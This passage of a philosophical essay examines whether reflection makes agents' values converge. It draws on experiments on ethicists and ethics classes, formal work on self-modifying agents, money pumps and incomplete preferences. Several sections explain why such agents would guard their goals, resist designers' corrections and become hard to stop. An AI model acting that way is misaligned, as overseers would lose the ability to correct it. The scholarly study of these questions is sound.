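| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to an email that seemed to come from a student | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Said they had not spoken to their mother for over 30 days | 10% | 11% | 8% |

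The ethicists held stricter views about meat, but they were about as likely as the other philosophers to have eaten it the evening before. On a secondary measure they did better, with 27 per cent saying they never ate mammals, compared with 20 and 14 per cent in the other two groups. But they seemed worse at returning library books. Among relatively obscure philosophy books on loan from leading libraries, 8.5 per cent of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of the rest.

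Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 measures and found a breach of some norm in 20.8 per cent of 8,477 observations of ethicists and in 21.1 per cent of 9,568 observations of other philosophers. Ethicists were also no more consistent than other professors. The overall correlation between moral attitudes and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors outside philosophy.

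These comparisons can't show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had never studied ethics. Perhaps people who struggle to behave well are more likely to take up the subject, in which case studying it may have improved their behavior. The researchers also chose measures that were easy to collect, and they note that nobody outside their group had yet confirmed the findings.

Experiments with students avoid the problem that people who choose to study ethics may differ from those who don't. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. About half the students read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while the others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who discussed meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel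 expected no detectable change.

Campus restaurants supplied 13,642 receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which left out most snacks and drinks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. In the meat group, 43 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group.

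The change seems to have come from many students eating a little less meat, since the receipts pointed to only one clear convert to vegetarianism. The effect lasted at least several weeks. The researchers also gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant, but only a third used them, and about 10 per cent of the users in each group chose a meatless meal. The article on charity may even have backfired, since students who had read its case against spending on luxuries were less inclined than the others to say they planned to avoid it. They may have resented the challenge or seen more clearly how much they would have to give up.

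The teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were all vegetarians, and many students had watched at least part of an optional video with scenes from factory farms, so the students might have responded to their teachers or the video more than to the argument. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second study, in which the teaching assistants had varied diets and only half the students were shown a video. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent among students who took the classes, but didn't change in a comparison group. The video had no detectable effect on opinions, though it may have strengthened the effect on purchases.

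The effect may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the students' purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

So moral teaching can change what people do, at least modestly and for a while, but years of moral thought don't reliably bring conduct into line with belief. It is less clear what follows for the sophisticated agents in Carlsmith's argument. A student who has decided to avoid meat has to stick to that decision at every meal, even when hungry and among friends eating burgers. Someone with a superintelligent AI might have to decide only once, and the AI could carry out the decision. Human weakness of will may therefore make the argument look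 weaker than it is. But the AI might have a similar failing, since language models also sometimes act against the values they state. And no assistant could help a person who doesn't want to do what they would recommend on reflection.

### Intense pursuit of unreflective values

Ruth isn't necessarily safer if agents ignore the values they would hold on reflection. Carlsmith's example of paperclips and staples showed that futures can also diverge when agents intensely pursue values they haven't reflected on. This could happen even between two people who would agree on reflection, so evidence that reflection makes values converge is reassuring only if people reflect before they act. For example, Ruth and Omar might both settle on contentment after a thousand years of thought. But if Omar gained control of the future this year and irreversibly filled it with exhilaration, their eventual agreement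 wouldn't help Ruth.

Carlsmith's qualification was that contradictory values may not be definite enough to optimise for. Whether this would protect Ruth, who wants only contentment, depends on where the contradiction lies. Suppose Omar prefers exhilaration to awe, awe to triumph, and triumph to exhilaration. He ranks none of the three best, and he might keep tearing down one world to build the next. But if he also prefers all three to contentment, none of the worlds he builds will contain any, because his values are definite enough to exclude it despite the contradiction.

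Daniel's conflict between equal concern and putting his partner first is of a different kind. If he controlled all the medical resources in the world, he couldn't search for the best way to use them, because his two beliefs would rank the same plans in opposite orders. He would first have to drop one belief or decide how much weight to give each, which is part of reflection. But he could do that quickly and carelessly and still be able to optimise for the result.

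## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself keeps its goals

Several AI researchers have argued that a computer program that can edit its own code would use this power to keep its goals as they are. People lack this power. If Daniel hastily drops his belief that his partner comes first and starts to use the world's medical resources impartially, he might change his mind again next year. The program could choose what goals it will have next year. If the researchers are right, any difference between two agents' goals when they gain this power may last as long as the agents do.

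### The pacifist and the pill

Imagine that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital*, an index of short articles on AI alignment, explains that he would refuse because he knows that more people would die if he took it. He judges the pill by its consequences, like any other act, and judges those consequences by the values he has when he decides. He can therefore refuse without believing that murderers are making a mistake or that he would be unhappy as one.

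Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that would reason in this way. The program searches for a proof that some rewrite of its own code would bring more utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds a proof, it makes the rewrite. It may replace any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs and its utility function. But it compares the options using its current utility function, so it adopts a new one only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old. The proof must also account for all the later rewrites that this one would lead to.

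In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would protect its goals. He imagined an agent that loves books until a chance mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it used to want. The benefit of a faster algorithm or the harm from a damaged goal would last for the rest of an agent's existence, so Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to spell out any goals that their designers had left implicit in the code.

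Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that the argument applies only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Gandhi would willingly drop a goal that was only a means, such as leading a march, if he learned that the march would end in a riot.

### Three ways to evaluate a change of goal

Whether an agent refuses the pill depends on how it evaluates its options. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument and found that it holds for one kind of agent but fails for two others. At each time step, the agent in their model acts, observes something and receives a utility between 0 and 1. It can also replace its utility function with any other at every step. It gives less weight to later utilities, multiplying them by a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 for each step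 of delay.

Let *u* be the agent's current utility function and *u*′ the one it is considering. Over two days, the three kinds of agent would value the change as follows.

- A hedonistic agent scores both days by the new function: *u*′(day one) + *γu*′(day two).
- An ignorant agent scores both days by its present function, and assumes that it will go on acting on that function: *u*(day one) + *γu*(day two, if it acts on *u*).
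- A realistic agent also scores both days by its present function, but predicts that it will act on the new one: *u*(day one) + *γu*(day two, if it acts on *u*′).

Suppose a robot looks after a library. Its utility function gives 0.8 to a day spent repairing books and 0 to a day spent doing nothing. On the first morning it finds a bug that would let it install a different utility function, one that gives every day a score of 1 whatever happens. It will repair books on day one either way, and on day two as well if it keeps its present function. If it installs the new one, it will have no reason to prefer any action on day two, so suppose it does nothing. To keep the sums simple, let the discount factor *γ* be 1.

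| Kind of agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of installing the new one | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | Declines |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general theorem for each kind. A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible score by installing the utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it changes its later self, so it may change itself by accident. But if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, all its later versions will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the original version would have chosen.

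The proof of this last result treats the choice of a successor as an action. If a possible successor would do worse than the original after some observation, choosing it has a lower expected value, so an agent that chooses perfectly won't choose it. The successor it does choose therefore also acts perfectly by the original function, and the same reasoning applies to the next choice. A realistic agent might still rewrite itself, for example to replace slow code with faster code that does the same job.

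### What the result needs

The result first requires the agent to judge futures by its current utility function. If the pacifist instead judged them by the utility function he would have later, he would take the pill if it would make him delighted with everything that followed. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that judges this way, which they call hedonistic, might, at worst, end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and could then be hard to stop. Ruth would be judging the same way if she accepted any reflection procedure that she would endorse afterwards, even brainwashing.

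Hedonistic agents differ from agents that simply have a strange goal. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose utility function tells it to maximize the number in a memory register that counts its wins. The robot would soon stop playing chess and increase the number directly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that in such cases the agent's goal hasn't changed and its designers were wrong about what the goal was.

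The agent must also foresee how a change would alter its later behavior. An ignorant pacifist might swallow the pill because he assumes he would stay peaceful whatever he wanted. A more mundane danger is that an agent unknowingly damages itself, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which of its actions would change it, but a real agent would have to learn this.

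Finally, the agent's utility function must not reward changes to itself. Omohundro imagines an agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible, and so has to rewrite the function to get what it wants. Bostrom gives the more familiar case of an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. The mathematical model rules out such cases by assuming that utility depends on what happens in the world and not on the agent's edits to itself. It also assumes that the world doesn't react to those edits. Omohundro and Bostrom both add, as a minor exception, that an agent might delete part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of storage and would almost never matter.

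None of these conditions requires the goal to be good. A murderer who reasoned like Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him a pacifist. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Real agents don't choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extended the model to slightly imperfect agents. It found a large difference between agents that choose imperfectly and agents that choose perfectly but with imperfect knowledge.

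Suppose an agent's choices never cost it more than a small amount *ε* of the total utility it expects, as measured from the first step. Because the agent discounts the future, a loss of *δ* at step *t* counts at the first step as only *γ*ᵗ⁻¹*δ*. The agent can therefore adopt a successor that will lose as much as *ε*/*γ*ᵗ⁻¹ from step *t* onwards. Nobody can lose more than the largest utility available, which is 1/(1 − *γ*), so the worst possible loss is

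min(*ε*/*γ*ᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − *γ*)).

If *γ* is 0.9 and *ε* is 0.1, the most an agent could gain is 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.9 by step 22, and the full 10 by step 45. The agent would have stayed within its limit, because a loss at step 45 counts for less than 1 per cent of its size when measured from the first step. In the same model, an equally imperfect agent that can't rewrite itself never falls more than 0.1 short.

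If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function differs from the correct one by up to *ε* for each possible history, it loses at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*), however long it runs. With *γ* at 0.9 and an error of 0.01, it loses no more than 0.2 out of 10. The losses from false beliefs about the environment, or from discounting the future too heavily, also have limits that don't grow with time. The agent treats its slightly wrong utility function as its own and protects it, so the error stays the same.

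Tětek and colleagues proved a worst-case result, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. The possible loss grows because of discounting, and it grows more slowly as *γ* gets closer to 1. Still, their result shows that an agent can lose its goals without ever making a mistake that looks large to it. Two identical copies might lose their goals in different ways and drift apart, even though neither had reflected on anything.

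The limit for agents with imperfect knowledge may not be very reassuring about Ruth and Omar, because it is small only if two utility functions nearly agree about every possible history. Ruth and Omar agree about toothache, but they might give opposite scores to a universe full of exhilaration. If so, the difference between them is large by the theorem's measure, even though it hardly ever shows.

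### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Even an agent that chooses perfectly might be unable to keep its goal, because the goal refers to things that turn out not to exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not include them. Its old utility function gives no score to anything in the new model.

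This agent can't decide what to do just by aiming to preserve its goals. It would have to choose the best translation using its old utility function, which doesn't apply to outcomes described in the new terms.

De Blanc proposed a translation method that matches situations in the old and new models so that both models predict, as nearly as possible, the same observations and the same results of each action. The agent then scores each new situation by the old ones it matches. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five places.

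De Blanc's program searched for a good match by starting from a random one and making small improvements until it could find no more. Different runs ended at different answers. The best of ten runs matched the old right-hand end with the new one, so the agent should go to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. But it matched the new middle place about equally with the second and third old places. If the agent had wanted to stand in the left half of the corridor, the method would have given the middle place a score of about a half. The agent's original goal doesn't determine whether that score is right.

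De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would need too much computation for large models. An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people usually want the agents they build to affect the outside world.

Two agents with the same goal could therefore come to want different things as they learn more science. Suppose Ruth and Omar both want as much happiness as possible, and then a better theory of the brain replaces the single idea of happiness with a dozen different states. If Ruth transfers her goal to one state and Omar transfers his to another, both could fairly claim to want what they have always wanted.

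### Promises and threats

An agent can sometimes serve its present goals better by giving them up, at least in part. Suppose an AI would gain 10 if Alice helped it, and promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 3. Once she has helped, it would do better to withhold the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so the AI gains nothing. But if the AI first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5, and lets her inspect the result, she can count on the reward, so she helps. The AI then gains 7 by the standard of its old utility function.

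Threats work in a similar way. If an AI visibly comes to value revenge for its own sake, other agents may leave it alone, and it may never have to carry out the threat. Omohundro attributes this idea to Carl Shulman.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that account for most cases of this kind: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. The agent still decides by its present values, as Gandhi did when he refused the pill. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the world doesn't react to an agent's edits, whereas Alice does.

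An agent doesn't always need to change itself to win trust. A reputation for honesty may be enough, although Miller and colleagues note that a single betrayal can sometimes be worth more than a reputation. An agent much more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need to win trust. But *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that a weak agent short of money might agree to start promoting a marketer's products for a fee. An agent that had lost a war might accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones if the alternative was destruction.

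Miller and colleagues also imagine thousands of AIs competing so fiercely that each can barely survive. Each one keeps giving up a little of its original goal to become better at influencing the others, until the survivors have almost the same utility function. Their values would have converged because of competition rather than reflection. Each AI might regret the result by the standard of its original values and still have had no better option.

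### A series of small changes

The pacifist who refuses one large pill might accept many small ones. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives, and he would still be very peaceful, so he might be willing to take five such pills and then stop. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of his original pacifism, and he doesn't mind sinking to 90 per cent. If each new Gandhi is willing to become another 5 per cent more murderous, the last one will kill everyone in sight.

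Alexander suggests that Gandhi could commit himself in advance, for example by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth pill.

A realistic agent that chose perfectly would judge the first pill by everything its later selves would do, including taking more pills, and would refuse it unless it could make sure of stopping in time. Schmidhuber's program would also have to consider the later pills before it could prove that the first was worth taking. So Gandhi's slide would require an agent that looks only a short way ahead or gives little weight to distant losses, like the imperfect agents that Tětek and colleagues studied, and as people often do.

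The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong fears that his own values might slide in this way if something extrapolated them. The first version of Armstrong wants to care more about other people. The second becomes perfectly impartial between humans and decides to care more about animals. The third wonders why he should value humans above animals at all. This is less clearly a failure than Gandhi's case, because the first Armstrong wanted to become more altruistic. He might welcome the final result or be appalled by it.

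The final Armstrong's satisfaction with himself wouldn't answer this. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that when an agent uses its own values to judge changes to them, the process can stop at many different sets of values, some of them nasty. An agent that reaches any of these will see no reason to change further. Two people with the same starting values could therefore take different small steps, end up with different values and each be content with them.

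### Agents that want to learn what is good

Goal preservation might also stop an agent from reflecting at all. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent that learns values through changes to its utility function will modify itself so that it stops learning. It judges those changes by its current utility function, so anything it learns later could lead it to pursue what it now considers the wrong goals.

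Suppose, as in the earlier made-up case, that Ruth has a 70 per cent chance of settling on contentment if she reflects and a 30 per cent chance of settling on exhilaration. If she wants contentment for its own sake and sees no value in exhilaration, reflecting is worth 0.7 to her and pursuing contentment without reflecting is worth 1. If she instead wants whichever experience she would choose on reflection, reflecting is worth 1 and pursuing contentment without reflecting is worth 0.7, because there is a 30 per cent chance that she would have chosen exhilaration.

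Ruth keeps her final goal in both cases. In the second, reflection changes only her belief about what would satisfy it. Miller and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the agent learns the answer, it changes what it does without having to change its utility function. The same goes for Alice, who helped the poor because she wanted to do whatever was best.

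This only works if the goal specifies what counts as an answer. An agent that wants whatever it would value on reflection needs an idealisation procedure, and it has as much reason to protect that procedure as another agent has to protect its love of contentment. If Ruth and Omar adopted different procedures, they could both spend a million years learning about value with open minds without ever questioning their procedures.

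People seem more relaxed than this about their values changing. Bostrom thinks this may be partly because we often don't know exactly what our final goals are, so what looks like a change in our values may be a discovery about them. But he accepts that people sometimes change the values themselves. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it. They may still be acting on their current values, if they already want to become a person who cares about someone else in that way or want experiences that only a parent can have.

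But we could explain almost any change of values this way. If a pacifist took the murder pill, we could say that he must have wanted to become a murderer. To test whether people preserve their final goals, we would need to know what those goals were before they made their choice.

### What happens to the difference between two agents

Suppose that today Ruth and Omar both become realistic agents who choose perfectly, with utility functions that cover everything they could discover about the world, and that neither has any reason to impress or appease anyone. Ruth wants contentment for its own sake and Omar wants exhilaration. In a million years they will still want these things, and their goals will be just as far apart. Goal preservation prevents any convergence or divergence that more reflection would have caused.

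The argument for goal preservation therefore gives us no reason to think that reflection makes values converge or diverge. But it does make timing important. If Ruth and Omar protect their values before reflecting, they will keep whatever difference they happen to have that day instead of whatever difference reflection would have left. Whether this would be a disaster for either of them depends on value fragility.

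The argument also applies only to agents whose goals are already settled, and doesn't explain how an agent comes to have a utility function. Daniel had no single utility function to protect while he believed in both equal concern and putting his partner first. If someone had offered him a pill to remove the second belief, the first would have given him a reason to take it and the second a reason to refuse.

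Omohundro expected AI systems to face conflicts like Daniel's. A robot that wants to play both chess and checkers has to work out how much weight to give each before it can protect that weighting. Two copies of the robot might settle on different weights, and each would then defend its own.

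## Whether reflection turns an agent into a maximiser

Daniel has many motives and no single utility function to protect. He loves his partner, believes in equal concern for everyone, keeps his promises and likes a tidy kitchen. If he reflected on these motives, would he end up maximising a single quantity? The answer matters for value fragility, because a person with many separate motives may never optimise intensely for anything.

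The best-known argument that reflection produces maximisers supports only the claim that it makes preferences consistent. Daniel's preferences could become consistent enough for a utility function to describe them without making him want as much as possible of one thing, such as happiness.

### Money pumps

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because each higher title costs him only $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

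The academic starts with A. He pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has A again and $60 less, and he would pay to repeat the trades.

If he knew about all the offers in advance, he could escape by reasoning backwards. He would see that once he held B he would pay to get A back, so taking B would return him to A with less money. He prefers C to that, so he would stop at C.

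Gustafsson therefore describes another set of offers that works on people who look ahead. The dean first asks for $20 to let the academic keep A and end the conversation. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B, and if he refuses that, C. The academic knows that if he refused B, he would then take C over A, and he prefers B to C. So refusing to pay would get him B, and he would rather have A, even with $20 less. He pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by turning down every offer.

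An academic who noticed this would have a reason to change one of his preferences, but the argument doesn't determine which one. He ends up wanting the professorship most if he reverses his preference for C over A, and the associate post most if he reverses his preference for A over B instead. Two people who start with the same cycle could therefore both become consistent and want different jobs.

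### From avoiding losses to maximising

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, the average utility of a gamble's outcomes weighted by their probabilities, if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
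- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

Gustafsson offers money pumps for the first three axioms and something close to one for continuity. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the theorem as one reason to expect agents to maximise utility, and adds that training usually scores AI agents' actions with a numerical reward. But it calls the theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, since no real agent could compare every possible course of events.

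Writers on AI risk have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will suffer losses it could have avoided. Elliott Thornley (2023) examined these theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The "Dutch book" results are about sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

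That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley focuses on completeness because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose Alice prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still prefers neither after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. She can still pick one when she has to, but picking the egg doesn't mean she ranks it higher.

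Gaps could leave Alice open to exploitation. Suppose she owns the egg and swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that she never choose something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Alice has given up the egg, so she would refuse the egg minus a dollar. If she knows the offers in advance, can predict her own later choices and has transitive strict preferences, this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness without making her act against a preference.

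Gustafsson would object that the egg is a sunk cost once Alice holds the album, and that she should consider only the options still open to her. Using this assumption and a principle of caution about later choices, he constructs a longer series of offers in which someone with gaps in their preferences ends up paying for what they could have kept. But his argument is about what rationality requires. What reflective agents will do depends on whether they can stick to a policy like Alice's, and people often stick to plans.

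*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves a more general result. Among the plans it currently finds acceptable, Petersen's agent avoids any that was previously worse than another. An agent that plans ahead this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

Gaps in an agent's preferences may still cause problems when it gambles. Suppose someone likes apples and oranges but can't rank trades of one for the other, and is offered a bet on a coin toss. On heads they gain three apples and lose an orange, and on tails they lose an apple and gain three oranges. On average they gain one of each, so they might prefer the bet to keeping what they have. But they won't prefer either outcome to what they had before. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, when there are enough options, agents with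 gaps must either sometimes prefer such bets or give up the independence axiom. It also calls completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory.

### Filling the gaps

An agent with gaps in its preferences might do better by filling them, even if nobody can exploit it. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue for this in *Why Not Subagents?* with an example in which they share a pizza and either can veto a swap of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

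John and David could agree that John will sometimes allow the swap to anchovy and David will sometimes allow the swap to pepperoni. If they choose the probability of allowing each swap carefully, they will have anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which they both prefer. A single agent with two conflicting motives could make the same bargain with itself, and its preferences would then be more complete.

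The argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers. It also assumes that they think about the future when making their agreement but consider each swap on its own, a combination Wentworth and Lorell admit is odd. Petersen's agent plans ahead throughout, so it can avoid sure losses without filling the gaps in its preferences. But agents that can't plan as well may gain by filling them.

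If agents do fill the gaps in their preferences, they may fill them differently. Suppose Priya and Tom are each planning an empty island, and they have identical preferences. Both care about homes and wilderness, and both prefer one use of land to another only if it is better for one of these and no worse for the other. They agree that scattered cottages are better than derelict farmland, but neither can rank towns, nature reserves and cottages against each other.

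Both decide to fill the gaps by giving homes a weight *t* and wilderness a weight 1 − *t*, a method discussed in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). The value of a square kilometre is then

*t* × homes + (1 − *t*) × wilderness.

Priya settles on a weight of 0.6 and Tom on 0.4.

| Use of a square kilometre | Homes | Wilderness | Priya's score | Tom's score |
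|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Nature reserve | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Cottages | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Derelict farmland | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Priya covers her island with a town, and Tom turns his into a nature reserve. Nothing in their shared preferences favoured 0.6 over 0.4. Tom gives Priya's island two thirds of the score he gives his own, but if their weights had been 0.9 and 0.1, he would have given it only a ninth. No weight makes cottages the best choice, because the town or the reserve always scores at least 5. Before they adopted weights, either of them could have built cottages without making a mistake.

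Priya and Tom could also have ended up with different islands without filling the gaps in their preferences. Petersen describes a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the agent is then just completing its preferences at the first step. Petersen is right that the mule's preferences haven't changed. But if someone chooses a plan for the whole future this way, the result may look much the same to everyone else as if they had preferred that plan all along.

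### Systematisation

Consistency doesn't require Daniel to care about fewer things, but the process Richard Ngo describes in *Value systematization* might lead him to. In systematisation, an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader values. Ngo compares this to physicists coming to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions.

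Systematisers have to trade off simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which is loyalty to their existing values. When Daniel can't reconcile equal concern with putting his partner first, he could make his values simpler by dropping the exception for his partner, but keeping it would be more conservative. Ngo thinks people become utilitarians when they care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. He also notes that people have a strong urge to systematise their morals but hardly any to systematise their taste in food, and he suspects that AI systems may systematise less than humans do.

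A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that someone who cares about three things for their own sake has no reason to replace them with a fourth, simpler value that explains them. They might use the fourth as a shortcut, but they would keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to settle hard cases. For example, someone may think it is right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever, wrong to push a man in front of it, and morally irrelevant whether they use a lever or their hands. They can't apply all these beliefs at once, and a simpler principle would tell them what to do.

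This gives a reflective agent a reason to make its values more definite, but not necessarily simpler. Another commenter pointed out that a person can resolve a conflict by adding an exception, and that chess experts often develop more detailed rules with more exceptions. Ngo himself describes the opposite of systematisation, in which values become narrower. For example, someone might begin by caring about friendship in general and end up caring mostly about a few particular friends.

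He also doubts that systematisation would usually end in something as strange as a paperclip maximiser. An AI system that started with ordinary goals would find such a future alien and undesirable, so it would hesitate to let its values change that much. Even a superintelligence would probably think in terms of large-scale concepts as well as small physical details, so "human flourishing" might not be much more complicated for it than "paperclips".

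Shard theory, a view held by some AI alignment researchers, suggests another way for many motives to survive reflection. On this view, an agent is a collection of motives, or shards, which together determine what it does, and many of them are tied to particular kinds of situation. Daniel's love for his partner might guide him at home, while his sense of fairness guides him at work. When he considers becoming an impartial maximiser, he still loves his partner, so he counts losing that love as a reason against it. His other motives may also give him reasons to keep it. For instance, he has promised to look after his partner, and he thinks the world is better if people keep their promises. On reflection, he might endorse most of his motives because each gives him reasons to keep others.

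Ngo has some sympathy with shard theory but thinks it overlooks how one-sided the result of such a negotiation could be. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means to good results, and start lying whenever it helps. But motives that survive a negotiation needn't remain limited to the situations that used to trigger them. Wentworth and Lorell's argument suggests that they could combine into a single utility function that gives some weight to each. Daniel would then be a maximiser who still cares about his partner, his promises and perhaps his kitchen.

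### What the picture of a maximiser assumes

Knowing that an agent has a utility function doesn't tell us much about what it will do. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses the researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour, even aimless twitching on the ground, maximises some utility function. The essay still argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure on agents to pursue goals. Riley Harris makes a related point in *Summary: Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which discusses a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales. To predict what an AI system will do from the fact that it avoids exploitation, we would have to know that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and be able to predict what such maximisers do.

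The usual picture of a maximiser includes several further assumptions. Carlsmith lists them in his discussion of the paperclip maximiser and argues that each needs its own defence.

Paperclip maximisers value resources linearly, so a second galaxy of paperclips is worth as much to them as the first. A complete ranking of outcomes doesn't imply linear value because, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) notes, many different utility functions fit the same ranking. Someone who prefers more galaxies to fewer could give one, two and three galaxies the values 1, 2 and 3, or the values 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The choice of values affects which gambles are worth taking. Suppose an agent can have a millionth of all resources for certain, or try to seize everything and get nothing if it fails. If it values resources linearly, it should try whenever its chance of success is above one in a million. If it gets 99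 per cent of its possible utility from that first millionth, it should try only if its chance is above 99 per cent.

Reflection gives some agents a reason to value resources linearly. Omar thinks that a happy person matters just as much if a billion other happy people already exist, so he should think the same about the next billion. But someone who mainly wants a good life for himself may never find a use for a second galaxy, however long he reflects. An agent with both kinds of concern will eventually spend most of its resources on the one that always benefits from more, as Omar did with his weak concern for others when he became very rich. Carlsmith argues that we can't assume every agent has a concern that always benefits from more resources.

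The paperclip maximiser also cares about every future century as much as this one. People who believe in equal concern may decide on reflection that a person's date of birth is no more relevant than their place of birth. Avoiding money pumps doesn't require this conclusion, because an agent can consistently value each year at, for example, 1 per cent less than the year before. A day of happiness a thousand years from now would then count for about one 23,000th as much as one today. A gardener who wants her roses to do well this summer has no goal that concerns the roses of the year 3000, so she isn't biased against them.

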